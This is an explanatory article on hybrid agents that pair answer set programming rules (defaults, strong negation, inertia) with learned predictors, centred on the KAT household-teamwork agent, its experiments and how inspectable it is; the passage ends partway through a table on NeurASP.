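# Agents that combine revisable commonsense rules with learned models, and whether they are easier to inspect

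## Rules with exceptions, causal axioms and learned models

A hybrid agent is an AI program that makes decisions using both explicit rules and models learned from data. People write most of the rules, in a formal language that a computer can reason with. The rules cover general knowledge, such as where things usually are or what happens when someone opens a fridge. The learned models cover what is hard to write down, such as what a cup looks like on camera or what a person in the kitchen will do next. Much general knowledge is only usually true, so these agents need default rules that allow exceptions. Researchers say they combine rules and learned models partly to improve performance. They also expect people to find such agents easier to understand and audit, an expectation that can be tested.

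A household agent that has to fetch a cookbook needs some idea of where to look first. In *Towards an Integrated Architecture for Transparent Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning*, Sridharan (2021) gives a robot assistant the knowledge that books are usually in the library, with the exception that cookbooks are in the kitchen. People use knowledge like this all day without noticing it, but it took logicians some effort to encode it in a machine.

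Suppose a designer gives an agent the rule "all books are in the library". But a cookbook is in the kitchen, and an object can only be in one place at a time, so the agent's knowledge now contains a contradiction. In classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove unrelated claims, such as that the milk is in the oven.

So the designer writes the exception into the rule: all books except cookbooks are in the library. But a book may also be in a bedroom or on loan to a neighbour, and the list of exceptions has no natural end. Worse, the agent must rule out every exception before it can use the rule. To conclude that a novel is in the library, it must first prove that the novel is not a cookbook, not in a bedroom, not on loan and so on, which takes so much knowledge about the novel that the agent would hardly need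 the rule.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. His *Circumscription* (1980) uses the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Anyone can add further conditions, and each one makes the rule harder to apply. The stock example in the later literature is a bird called Tweety. *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), a note from McCarthy's files, reports that Marvin Minsky used Tweety that year to cast doubt on mathematical logic as a language for common sense. Birds fly, except for ostriches, penguins, dead birds, birds with casts on their wings, and other exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. These unforeseen exceptions are the main obstacle, because no list can include them.

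### Conclusions that new information can withdraw

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. McCarthy explains that this is because each step of a proof rests on premises or earlier steps, so extra premises leave every step valid. This is the right behavior for geometry, but the household agent has to conclude "library" on hearing "book" and drop that conclusion on hearing "cookbook".

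In non-monotonic reasoning, reasoners draw conclusions but "reserve the right to retract" them when they get new information (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Non-monotonic Logic*, 2001). Two formal versions appeared at about the same time. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) proposed default logic, which treats a conclusion reached by default as a belief that later observations may modify or overturn. McCarthy's circumscription is a rule for conjecturing that a property holds only for the things that the known facts imply have it. For example, if no known fact implies a fault in the boat, we can conjecture that the boat has no fault.

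McCarthy considered using probabilities instead of rules with exceptions, and rejected the idea. He argued that a person who hears a puzzle about crossing a river assumes the normal case, with no bridge and no sea monster, before even thinking of bridges or sea monsters, let alone how likely they are. Some method therefore has to supply the normal case first. His argument still allows probabilities to be used afterwards, and current household agents use both. The agent in *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026) is meant to handle "eggs are usually in the fridge" alongside a report that it is 90% sure it saw the eggs on the kitchen table.

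### Answer set programming

Both household projects write their rules in answer set programming (ASP), a language of rules with defaults and exceptions. A program called a solver computes the rules' answer sets, each of which is a coherent set of conclusions that the rules support. In *Answer Set Programming*, a tutorial that grew out of a 2009 summer school, Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner write that ASP appeals to programmers because they can state the problem, leave the solving to the machine, and write the rules in any order without changing the result.

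Tweety's case takes three lines, with t standing for Tweety.

```
bird(t).
flies(X) if bird(X), not ab(X).
ab(X)    if penguin(X).
```

An atom is an expression, such as bird(t), that is either true or false. The part of a rule before "if" is its head and the part after is its body. A comma in the body means "and". Working ASP code uses ":-" in place of "if". A line with no body is a fact. The capital X is a variable, and a rule with a variable is shorthand for all the rules made by replacing the variable with a name. Here t is the only name, so the program amounts to one fact and two rules about Tweety.

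The atom ab(X) means that X is abnormal in the respect that matters here. It comes from McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), in which the reasoner assumes as little abnormality as the facts allow. The designer can leave the flying rule unchanged and add each newly discovered exception as a separate rule with ab in its head.

The "not" in the second line is default negation. "Not ab(t)" is true when the program cannot derive ab(t). This definition is circular, because what the program can derive depends in turn on which "not" conditions are true. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), resolved this by guessing a set of atoms M and testing it as follows.

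1. Delete every rule that has "not a" in its body for some atom a in M. If the guess is right, that rule cannot apply.
2. Delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. If the guess is right, those conditions are true and need no further attention.
3. The rules left over, called the reduct, contain no negation. Start from the facts and apply the rules until nothing new appears.
4. If the result is exactly M, then M is an answer set. Gelfond and Lifschitz called it a stable model.

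Suppose M is {bird(t), flies(t)}. The atom ab(t) is not in M, so step 1 deletes nothing and step 2 strips "not ab(t)" from the flying rule. The reduct is:

```
bird(t).
flies(t) if bird(t).
ab(t)    if penguin(t).
```

From bird(t) the rules give flies(t). They give nothing more, since nothing makes Tweety a penguin. The result equals M, and M passes.

Other guesses fail, such as M = {bird(t), ab(t)}, which makes Tweety abnormal for no particular reason. Step 1 deletes the flying rule, and the remaining rules yield only bird(t), which differs from M. In classical logic, with "not" read as plain falsehood, this guess would be acceptable because it makes every rule true and no smaller subset of it does. ASP excludes it because no rule produces ab(t). Since an exception must be produced by a rule, a default rule can work without a check of every conceivable exception.

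Adding the fact penguin(t) changes the answer set. The old conclusions plus the new fact give M = {bird(t), penguin(t), flies(t)}. The flying rule stays in the reduct as before, but the third rule now yields ab(t), which is not in M, so M fails the test. If M is instead {bird(t), penguin(t), ab(t)}, step 1 deletes the flying rule and the remaining rules yield bird(t), penguin(t) and ab(t), so M passes. This is the only answer set, so the new fact has removed flies(t) from the agent's conclusions without any change to the rules.

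Each version of the Tweety program has exactly one answer set. According to Eiter and colleagues, this is guaranteed if no atom in a program depends on itself through a "not". Two short rules are enough to violate this condition.

```
p if not q.
q if not p.
```

If the guess is {p}, the second rule disappears and the first becomes the fact p, so {p} passes. The set {q} passes by the same steps. The empty set fails because both rules become facts, and {p, q} fails because both rules disappear. The program therefore has two answer sets and does not rank one above the other. Eiter and colleagues illustrate this with a man named Dilbert, who is single unless he is a husband and a husband unless he is single.

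A cautious reader of such a program accepts only skeptical conclusions, which are true in every answer set. A less cautious reader also accepts credulous conclusions, which are true in at least one. "Dilbert is a man" is a skeptical conclusion. "Dilbert is single" and "Dilbert is a husband" are only credulous conclusions, and no answer set contains both. Which standard an agent should use depends on what it is about to do. A credulous conclusion is reason enough to look for an object in a room, because looking takes little effort, but the agent should have a skeptical conclusion before it throws something away.

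A program may also have no answer set. The rule "p if not p" has none, because if p is left out the rule requires it, and if p is included nothing supports it. Gelfond and Lifschitz regarded programs with several answer sets, or none, as outside their theory, but programmers later found uses for both. They write rules that give one answer set for each solution to a problem, and add constraints that work like "p if not p" to rule out any candidate that breaks a requirement. A robot's planning problem can be written this way, with each answer set containing one workable plan.

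### Not known to be true, and known to be false

Default negation means only that a program cannot derive an atom, not that the atom is false. When Tweety turned out to be a penguin, the program stopped deriving flies(t), but it never derived that Tweety cannot fly. To let programs state that something is false, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second negation, now usually called strong negation. It is written with a minus sign, so -p means that p is false, and an answer set contains -p only if some fact or rule produces it. An atom can then be true, false or unknown, and no answer set may contain both p and -p.

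Eiter and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of McCarthy's, an agent that has to walk across a railway line if no train is coming. The designer could write either of these rules:

```
walk if at_crossing, not train_approaches.
walk if at_crossing, -train_approaches.
```

The first rule lets the agent cross the tracks if it has no evidence of a train, so an agent with a broken camera crosses. The second lets it cross only after establishing that the line is clear. The rules differ by one symbol and agree whenever the agent's information is complete, so a reviewer who tests the agent only with a working camera will not find the difference.

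The two negations together give a neat way to write defaults. In the household program below, R1 and R2 stand for rooms.

```
in(B, library) if book(B), not -in(B, library).
in(B, kitchen) if cookbook(B), not -in(B, kitchen).
-in(B, R1)     if in(B, R2), R1 ≠ R2.
```

The agent has three rules: a book is in the library unless something shows that it is not, a cookbook is in the kitchen unless something shows that it is not, and nothing is in two rooms at once. If the agent sees a novel in the bedroom, the third rule implies that the novel is not in the library, so the library default no longer applies to it. Nobody has to list exceptions such as novels at bedtime, because any evidence that a book is somewhere else counts as an exception.

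With a cookbook that nobody has seen lately, though, the program misbehaves. The cookbook is a book, so both defaults apply to it. If the library default goes first, the third rule blocks the kitchen default, and if the kitchen default goes first, the third rule blocks the library default. This is "p if not q; q if not p" again, in household dress, and the program has one answer set with the cookbook in the library and another with it in the kitchen. A person reading the rules will take for granted that the more specific one wins. ASP has no such principle built in, and the designer has to supply it:

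```
in(B, library) if book(B), not ab(B), not -in(B, library).
ab(B)          if cookbook(B).
```

The first of these lines replaces the old library default, and the second switches the default off for cookbooks. The program now has one answer set, in which the cookbook is in the kitchen. Sridharan's robot also has ranked defaults: books are usually in the library, and if not there, in the office.

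### Actions, change and the frame problem

To plan, the agent also needs to know what its actions do. Causal axioms are rules about actions and change, and they refer to fluents, which are properties of the world that can change over time, such as where a cup is or whether the fridge is open. Dodampegama and Sridharan write their causal axioms in an action language, a notation for such rules, and a script translates them into ASP. They give one example of each of the language's three forms. In the examples, A is an agent, E an appliance, O an object, and L1 and L2 are locations.

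```
open(A, E) causes opened(E)
-at(A, L1) if at(A, L2), L1 ≠ L2
impossible grab(A, O) if on(O, E), -opened(E)
```

The top line is a causal law, which gives the effect of an action. When an agent opens an appliance, the appliance is open afterwards. The middle line is a state constraint, which relates fluents to one another at a single moment. It rules out an agent being in two places at once, as the household program above ruled out a book being in two rooms. The last line is an executability condition, which gives circumstances in which an action cannot take place, in this case grabbing an object from a closed appliance. The minus sign in that line is strong negation, so the condition blocks the grab when the agent knows that the door is closed, but not when the door's state is unknown.

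After translation, every fluent and action carries a time step. The expression holds(F, I) means fluent F is true at step I, and occurs(A, I) means action A takes place at step I. The causal law becomes an ordinary rule in which holds(opened(E), I+1) follows from occurs(open(A, E), I).

When the agent opens the fridge, the causal law yields that the fridge is open at the next step. The three axioms do not settle whether the milk is still inside or the cookbook is still on the counter, since each gives only changes, constraints or obstacles. The designer could add a statement for every combination, such as that opening the fridge does not move the cookbook or switch on the toaster. An agent with 30 actions and 200 fluents would need something like 6,000 of these statements, nearly all of them obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) defines the frame problem,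 for AI researchers, as the challenge of representing the effects of actions without also writing out all these non-effects.

The solution to the frame problem is to make persistence a default. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985), an abstract for a conference talk, states this common sense law of inertia as "Generally, things remain as they were". ASP can express it in two rules, however many actions and fluents there are.

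```
holds(F, I+1)  if holds(F, I), not -holds(F, I+1).
-holds(F, I+1) if -holds(F, I), not holds(F, I+1).
```

Two inertia rules keep a true fluent true and a false fluent false unless something changes it. Suppose the fridge is closed at step 0 with the milk inside, and the agent opens it. The causal law yields holds(opened(fridge), 1), which blocks the second inertia rule for that fluent, so the closed state does not carry over. No rule implies that the milk has moved, so the first inertia rule keeps it in the fridge. At step 1 the fridge is open, so the executability condition no longer applies and the agent can grab the milk.

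An action generally leaves things unchanged, but this commonsense law of inertia has exceptions. Moving an object does not normally change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that classical logic cannot express the law, because the exceptions are open-ended and an agent has to be able to use the law before anyone has thought of them all. The law also proved difficult to formalise correctly. McCarthy's early treatment gave wrong answers on a small puzzle that became famous as the Yale shooting problem.

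Inertia rules can leave an agent with stale beliefs. If the agent last saw the cookbook on the counter and somebody has since moved it unseen, the agent will believe it is still there until an observation contradicts this. Dodampegama and Sridharan exempt some fluents from inertia for a related reason. Their agent takes a teammate's position from sensors at each step instead of assuming that the teammate is still where it last saw them.

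### What learned models add

A learned model is any component that gets its behaviour by fitting data. The term covers both a small decision tree, which reaches an answer through a few yes-or-no tests, and a large language model (LLM) with billions of adjustable numbers. A person can learn far more by inspecting the tree than by inspecting the LLM, and people tend to overlook this difference when they contrast rules with "machine learning" as if it were one thing.

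Perception is one of two areas where rules fall short. An axiom about cups is useless until something connects the symbol "cup" to the objects in front of the camera, a link that researchers call grounding. In Sridharan's robot, learned components infer the spatial relations between objects from camera images and pass the results to the reasoner as ASP statements. These results are often uncertain, but once one is probable enough, the architecture records it as a certain fact, and the rules are then applied without accounting for the remaining uncertainty.

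Learned models are also useful for prediction, particularly of people. No axiom in the household program predicts whether the human will fetch the eggs or start the coffee next. A designer could write defaults for this, but habits differ between households and change over time, and the agent may never have met this person. Dodampegama and Sridharan report that reasoning with prior knowledge alone performs poorly in such cases. Their agent therefore learns small decision trees that forecast its teammates' actions, and the first version needs only 1,000 recorded examples. The agent can represent a forecast as somebody else's action, such as the human grabbing the eggs, and then apply the causal axioms and inertia rules to it as it would to any other event.

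Rules can supply knowledge that is hard to learn from data. One line of text can state that nobody can take milk out of a closed fridge, in any kitchen. A model that learns to act from examples alone needs enough examples of failed attempts to learn this, and Sridharan points out that deep networks often need many labelled examples, which are hard to provide in complex settings.

### What it means to inspect an agent

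Sridharan also claims that people can understand and modify such a robot's behaviour more easily than that of systems that use only probabilistic reasoning or that reason with all their knowledge at once. This claim is hard to test because "understand" is vague. A more precise measure of how inspectable an agent is would be how well a person can trace its past decisions, predict its future ones, find the cause of an error, and foresee what a correction will do. An agent can make some of these easy and others hard, so it helps to consider what answer set programming offers for each.

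The main advantage of rules is that a person can trace their conclusions. Every atom in an answer set is the head of some rule whose body is true, and the chain of rules leads back to facts. The chain cannot be circular, so "a if b" and "b if a" alone support neither a nor b. The chain or tree of rules and facts behind a conclusion is its justification. If the agent went to the library for a novel, the justification contains the library default and the fact that the novel is a book, and a person can read both. It also depends on two absences, since nothing showed that the novel was abnormal or elsewhere. Absences are harder to read because, to see why ab(novel) is missing, a person must check every rule that could have produced it and find the unmet condition in each. Where a fact came from a camera or a forecast, the chain stops at the output of a learned model.

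Prediction is harder, and only partly because of the number of rules. When no atom depends on itself through a "not", there is a single answer set, and a solver finds it in time proportional to the size of the program after names have replaced the variables. A person could work through a small case by hand. Without that restriction, Eiter and colleagues note, deciding whether an answer set exists is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed answer can be checked quickly but finding one can take exponential time. If a program has two answer sets, the rules alone do not determine which room the agent will try for the cookbook. The choice may depend on a cost function that the agent minimises, or only on the order in which the solver searches.

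When a wrong conclusion has a short justification, a person has only a few possible errors to check: a false fact, a bad rule, or a missing exception. Errors are harder to locate when the program produces no conclusion to trace. If the camera reports the cookbook in the kitchen and also in the bedroom, the program contains both in(c, kitchen) and -in(c, kitchen), and it has no answer set. The agent then has no conclusions about the cookbook or even about the milk, the fridge and its own location, and the empty result does not show that a faulty camera reading was the cause. Dodampegama and Sridharan guard against this with rules that let their agent assume an initial default was wrong when its knowledge conflicts.

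Foreseeing the effect of a correction sounds easy for a program that anyone can read, and with Tweety it was easy. It can go wrong in very small programs. Eiter and colleagues give this one:

```
b if not c.
c if not b.
a if not a.
a if b.
```

Its only answer set is {a, b}, so the agent already concludes a. If someone checks that a is true and adds it as a fact, the agent loses b as a skeptical conclusion. The third rule had been eliminating every candidate in which a had no other support. Once a is a fact, that rule has no effect, and {a, c} becomes a second answer set. Eiter and colleagues add that this cannot happen as long as no atom depends on itself through a "not", so a designer who keeps to that restriction can confirm the agent's beliefs without changing its other conclusions. Learned models have no comparable restriction that a designer can check by reading. The usual way to correct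 them is to add training data, and someone then has to run the new model on the old cases to find out which other predictions changed.

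## A household agent that plans with rules and predicts with learned models

Dodampegama and Sridharan call their household agent KAT, for knowledge-guided ad hoc teamwork. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent cooperates with others without agreeing beforehand who will do what. KAT works in VirtualHome, a 3D simulator of a home, where it shares household tasks with a simulated human. A separate program gives both of them the same task, such as making breakfast, and neither learns the next task until they finish the current one. They cannot talk to each other. The simulator gives both of them the location of every object, so the experiments test KAT's planning and prediction but not its perception.

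To be useful, KAT has to predict what the human is about to do and which task will come next. It uses learned models for both predictions and an ASP solver for planning.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose the task is breakfast, which means getting cereal, milk and toast to the table. Before each action, KAT goes through the following steps.

1. An LLM guesses which task will follow breakfast, and a conventional program called the validator corrects the guess.
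2. Small decision trees predict the human's next action, such as picking up the cereal.
3. KAT works out what the home will look like after that action.
4. It selects the objects and places that matter for the current task and the next one.
5. It writes a rule program containing the axioms, the current state, the prediction and both goals.
6. The solver computes an answer set, which contains a plan.
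7. KAT carries out the first action in the plan while the human carries out an action of their own.
8. KAT compares what the human did with the prediction, and revises the trees if they keep getting it wrong.

The cycle then starts again from the new state and continues until the task is complete.

The prediction enters the program as somebody else's action, with the label "exo" for exogenous. If the trees predict that the human will pick up the cereal, the program gains a line like this one:

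```
occurs(exo_grab(human, cereal), 0).
```

The solver can now leave the cereal to the human and send KAT for the milk. In Dodampegama and Sridharan's breakfast example, the answer set includes these atoms:

```
occurs(move(agent, fridge), 0)
occurs(open(agent, fridge), 1)
occurs(grab(agent, milk), 2)
holds(in_hand(agent, milk), 3)
```

The first three atoms begin KAT's plan, and the last is the expected result. If several plans would work, the solver chooses one by a criterion such as total cost.

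The trees are right about 85% of the time, but the program cannot represent uncertainty, so it treats each prediction as a fact. KAT can also look several steps ahead by predicting an action, working out its effect and predicting again. If the errors were independent, three predictions in a row would all be right about 61% of the time. KAT's plan may therefore depend on help that the human doesn't give. Replanning after every action limits the effect of these errors. In one published run, KAT and the human both tried to get the same slice of bread, the human got it, and KAT made a new plan that began with the cutlets.

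The justification for a plan includes such a prediction but not the reasons for it. To find out why KAT expected the human to pick up the cereal, a reviewer has to look at the trees.

### Trees with an exit at every level

KAT uses fast-and-frugal trees, which have one yes-or-no question at each level and an exit at each level. One of the two answers ends the process with a prediction, and the other leads to the next question. At the last level both answers are exits. A tree for predicting whether the human will pick up a book could look like this (the questions are invented for illustration):

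```
Is the human already holding two objects?   yes: will not grab it
Does the current task need a book?          no:  will not grab it
Did the human just go to the bookshelf?     yes: will grab it

no:  will not grab it
```

A fast-and-frugal tree with eight questions has nine exits, while an ordinary decision tree eight questions deep can have 256, because every answer can lead to another question. A person can read a whole fast-and-frugal tree in a few seconds and see which question decided the case.

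Each tree covers a single action, so KAT needs a set of them for each teammate, and another small decision tree combines their outputs into one predicted action. The trees' inputs include the human's last two actions, their position, what they are holding, the current task, and whether guests are coming. Dodampegama and Sridharan built the first version from 1,000 examples recorded from a few hand-coded behaviours.

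They chose such simple models because of ecological rationality, a theory the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer developed from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. To find the best decision, an agent needs to know what could happen and how likely each possibility is. An agent that has just met its teammate does not know this, so it may be unable to find the best decision, however much computing power it has. Under this theory, an agent should settle for a good enough decision and use simple rules that ignore most of the available information.

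Ignoring information can even improve predictions. A model with many adjustable numbers can overfit, which means it fits coincidences in a small sample, such as the human making coffee on the three mornings when it rained, and then predicts badly on new days. A tree with three or four questions is less prone to this, but it also misses real patterns that depend on combinations of many facts. Which effect is larger depends on the environment, so under the theory, designers should compare several simple methods on new data before choosing one.

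In *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022) compared two kinds of model for Fort Attack, a simulated game in which three guards defend a fort against three attackers. They chose fast-and-frugal trees over a form of linear regression that favours giving every factor equal weight. Both models were simple, and the household experiments do not include a larger model trained on the same 1,000 examples either. The 85% therefore shows that small trees can predict adequately, but not that they predict better than a more complex model would.

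Small trees are also quick to replace when a teammate behaves differently from expected. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, gave the agent several sets of trees and let it switch between them during the game. Each set starts with 100 points for each of the other players. When a set mispredicts a player's action, it loses points equal to the error in position plus a tenth of the error in orientation, and the agent uses the set with the most points. Switching raised the guards' win rate from 63% to 73% when the other players followed simple hand-written strategies, and from 47% to 55% when they followed neural networks the agent had never seen. A simpler version with a fixed penalty for every mistake won 45% of games with the neural networks, slightly less than with no switching.

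### Planning at two levels of detail

A home with many objects is a hard planning problem even for a fast solver. Dodampegama and Sridharan estimate that their household can be in about 10^25 different states with just one agent and one human. KAT makes the problem smaller by describing the home at two levels of detail. At the coarse level there are rooms and whole objects, such as the kitchen and a cup. At the fine level the kitchen consists of a table, a counter and a fridge, and the cup has a handle and a body. Rules called bridge axioms connect the two levels:

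```
at(A, Room) if at*(A, Place), component(Place, Room)
```

The star marks the fine level. If an agent is at the fridge, and the fridge is part of the kitchen, then the agent is in the kitchen. The designers can state conditions under which every coarse step, such as going from the office to the kitchen, can be carried out by a sequence of fine steps. When those conditions hold, KAT can make a coarse plan without checking whether it is possible at the fine level.

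The fine-grained description of the whole home is too large to reason with at once, so KAT uses only the part relevant to the current step. To fetch a cup of tea from the kitchen, an agent in the office needs the places and objects in those two rooms and can ignore the bedroom. KAT removes everything else, and the rules that apply to it, from the program before calling the solver. With this restriction, planning up to 20 steps took 0.44 seconds on average. The time hardly changed when two or three KAT agents worked with the human, because each agent plans separately.

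Zooming makes KAT's decisions easier to review because the program behind each one is much shorter than the full description of the home. But KAT writes a new program for every action, so the main file of rules is not enough, and a reviewer needs a copy of the program used at the time. If KAT wrongly leaves out an object, the program will not mention it, and the reviewer has to check the selection step to find the mistake.

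### Guessing the next task

A person who is getting eggs from the fridge for breakfast will often take out the lunch ingredients too. KAT can do this only if it predicts that it will make lunch. It gets this prediction by prompting GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, to act as a household assistant and complete the day's routine from a list of possible tasks. The prompt includes two routines from earlier days, with an explanation of why the tasks came in that order.

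The validator then compares the LLM's answer with KAT's information about similar days. It removes tasks that do not fit and puts the rest in the human's preferred order. Without the example routines or the validator, GPT-4o mini suggested breakfast, coffee, setting up the workstation and packing a bag for a weekday when the human was working from home. But the human wanted the workstation ready before the coffee and did not need to pack a bag. With both additions, KAT produced the expected routine of breakfast, workstation, coffee and lunch.

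The validator never adds a task. On a weekend with guests, the correct routine was breakfast, setting the table, lunch and cleaning the dishes. The LLM suggested the first three and then serving snacks. The validator removed the snacks because this human usually did not want any after lunch, but the list still lacked cleaning the dishes. The removal raised precision, the share of suggested tasks that are correct, from three out of four to three out of three, but left recall, the share of correct tasks that the list includes, at three out of four.

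The results for 100 routines show the same pattern. The validator raised the LLM's precision from 0.78 to 0.99, but its recall only from 0.76 to 0.78. Dodampegama and Sridharan also tried a simple statistical model that guessed the next task from past routines. Its precision (0.75) and recall (0.76) were almost the same as the uncorrected LLM's. They conclude that past data alone are not enough and that the LLM with a validator works better. However, the validator also uses past data, and they do not report how well the statistical model would have done with a validator. Most of the improvement comes from the validator, and the LLM may be replaceable.

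A smaller test on 20 routines supports the same conclusion. Without the validator or any of the prompting techniques, the team needed 1.21 times as many steps as with both. Adding only prompting techniques reduced this ratio to 1.16 or 1.17, while adding only the validator reduced it to 1.05. This is good for inspection because the validator, the part that matters most, consists of a program that people can read and a record of past days.

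### What each part contributes

Dodampegama and Sridharan measured the value of each learned component with an ablation test, in which they removed the component and counted how many steps the team then needed. They ran every version on the same 100 task routines, each a day's sequence of household tasks. Since some routines are much longer than others, they divided each version's steps by those of the full version of KAT on the same routine and averaged the ratios. The full version took 26.8 steps and 361 seconds on average.

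| Version | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full KAT | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without predicting the human's actions | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Without anticipating the next task | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Without either | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| LLM chooses the actions directly | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All these differences are statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The times cover only the actions in the simulator, not KAT's planning.

On a routine of average length, removing KAT's predictions of the human's actions adds about three steps, while removing task anticipation adds about eight. The predictions mainly prevent duplicated work. In one example, the team finished in 28 steps with predictions and 34 without, because without them KAT and the human kept going for the same items, including a cupcake and a candy bar. Anticipating tasks saves trips. For example, when KAT went to the bedroom for a board game, it picked up wine for the guests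 from the cellar on the way.

A related experiment also supports anticipating tasks. In *Combining LLM, Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning, and Human-in-the-loop Feedback*, Fu, Jauw and Sridharan asked five people to arrange household tasks in a natural order, then had an agent carry them out in VirtualHome. On one person's sequences, a rule-based planner needed 761 actions when it planned one task at a time and 659 when it also planned for the next task. The saving is smaller than KAT's, even though the agent always received the correct next task instead of having to guess it.

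The last row of the table is for an agent that used GPT-4o mini instead of a solver. The LLM received a description of the home, the available actions and the main rules, and chose each action itself. The experimenters explained its mistakes and let it try again up to three times in each trial. It still broke rules in the prompt, including one marked as critical, for example by trying to move straight to a desk that was not next to it. The LLM also planned for only one task at a time, so the fairest comparison is with the rule-based planner that has neither predictions nor anticipation. That planner took 1.4 times as many steps as full KAT, and the LLM took 1.5 times as many.

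Fu and colleagues found a larger difference with GPT-4o, a bigger model. GPT-4o completed 64% of the tasks when planning one at a time, while the rule-based planner completed 96.5%. The rule-based planner completed 98.5% when it also prepared for the next task.

These LLM results are out of date. GPT-4o mini is far behind current models, and although the table was published in June 2026, its figures had already appeared in a 2025 conference paper, Dodampegama and Sridharan's *Reasoning with Commonsense Knowledge and Decision Heuristics*. They show that a small, old model planned badly in this home, but they don't establish a limit on what LLMs can do. A current model might follow the movement rules without help, which would weaken the performance argument for the solver but not the argument that a person can check its plan against written rules.

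The human in these experiments is also a program. In *Collaborating with Ad Hoc Agents through Reasoning and Learning*, Dodampegama and Sridharan explain that it chooses its actions with its own ASP rules. These include preferences, such as toasting the bread before preparing the cereal, and actions that KAT does not have, such as eating. Dodampegama and Sridharan make some of its actions fail at random, so it is not perfectly predictable. They say that tests with real people would have been impractical because they needed so many trials. But a teammate that follows fixed rules is probably easier for a small tree to predict than a person who gets distracted or changes their mind, so the 85% accuracy may not carry over to a real home.

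### Comparisons with purely learned agents

Dodampegama and Sridharan write that KAT performs as well as or better than "a purely data-driven baseline" while using far fewer resources. In the household experiments, they compare it with only one purely learned agent, in which GPT-4o mini chooses the actions. They don't include an agent trained for ad hoc teamwork because they could not find an existing system with all of KAT's abilities. The claim about resources is hard to assess here because KAT also calls GPT-4o mini and so depends on the same resource-intensive training.

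The earlier Fort Attack experiments are a somewhat better test. In 2022, Dodampegama and Sridharan trained the trees on 10,000 examples from hand-written strategies, and the trees predicted the other players' actions with 60% to 87% accuracy. They then replaced one guard in a team of neural networks with their hybrid agent. The team won more often under all four strategies they tried, and in the hardest case its win rate rose from 7% to 16%. But the replaced guard was not necessarily a strong player, because the game's developers had saved these networks at different points in training to show a range of strategies.

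They also compared the hybrid guard with a stronger baseline, GPL. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Hopner and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPL as a learning method for teams whose members come and go. The hybrid guard's shots hit an attacker more often than GPL's under three of the four strategies, and about as often under the fourth. GPL had trained for 9.6 million steps, nearly a thousand times the number of examples used to train the trees.

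This comparison has serious weaknesses. The experimenters took GPL's results from published work instead of running it themselves. In that work, Rahman and colleagues measured shooting accuracy during training, while the mix of teammates changed and players who had been shot returned to the game. They used accuracy to study how GPL learned, but the training rewarded GPL mostly for keeping attackers out of the fort. An agent can also improve its accuracy by taking only easy shots, which may not protect the fort. Without GPL's win rate under the same conditions, the experiment cannot show which agent is the better guard.

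The best evidence that the hybrid agent performs as well as learned agents comes from simulated soccer. In the 2023 experiments, it joined a team of attackers trying to score, with players from past robot soccer competitions as teammates and opponents. The table gives the percentage of games in which the attackers scored. PPAS (2021) and PLASTIC (2017) are learned agents.

| Game | Hybrid | Rules alone | PPAS | PLASTIC |
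|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attackers, 2 defenders | 79 | 67 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 attackers, 5 defenders | 30 | 26 | 20 | 20 |

The hybrid matched both learned agents in the small game and beat them in the large one. It learned to predict each type of player from 300 games, which Dodampegama and Sridharan say is orders of magnitude fewer training examples than the learned agents used. Scoring is the purpose of the game, so it is a more relevant measure than shooting accuracy was in Fort Attack. The figures for PPAS and PLASTIC again come from their own publications, but those experiments used the same competition teams.

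In a further test, where players could see only part of the field, the hybrid's team scored in 71% of small games, against 76% for the original competition teams, and in 18% of large games, against 20%. Dodampegama and Sridharan describe the differences as not significant. If each figure comes from 1,000 games, as their description of the experiments suggests, the five-point gap in small games is about two and a half standard errors. Chance would not usually produce a gap that large, so the hybrid's team was probably a little worse in small games.

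Comparing the number of training examples also leaves out the work of writing the rules. The hybrid starts with knowledge about shooting angles, movement and ball control that a learned agent has to get from experience. Dodampegama and Sridharan say that writing down this knowledge takes much less effort than training a purely learned system, but they do not report how long the writing took.

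## Other ways to connect rules and learned models

KAT's learned models pass a predicted action or task to its rules, which treat the prediction as certain. Other hybrid agents divide the work differently. *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming* (Rader and Russo, 2025) sorts them by which parts are fixed in advance and which are learned. Inspecting such an agent also requires knowing what passes from one part to the other, because a justification built from rules can't be traced back any further than that. A neural network can supply facts with probabilities attached, or an LLM can translate language into facts for hand-written rules, or even write the rules as well.

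### A neural network supplies the facts

NeurASP is an extension of ASP that keeps a network's uncertainty instead of discarding it. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *NeurASP*, introduce it with the task of adding two handwritten digits, each in its own image. In slightly simplified notation, the program is:

```
image(a).
image(b).
neural digit(X) in {0, ..., 9} if image(X).
sum(N1 + N2) if digit(a) = N1, digit(b) = N2.
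```

The third line is a neural atom. It means that each image shows exactly one digit and that a neural network gives the probability of each digit. The network only has to recognize digits, since the last line does the addition.

Two digits can be read in 100 ways, and each reading gives one answer set. Suppose the network gives the first image a 0.6 probability of being a 3 and 0.4 of being a 5, and gives the second image probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 for the same digits. Then only four answer sets have a probability above zero.

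| First image | Second image | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
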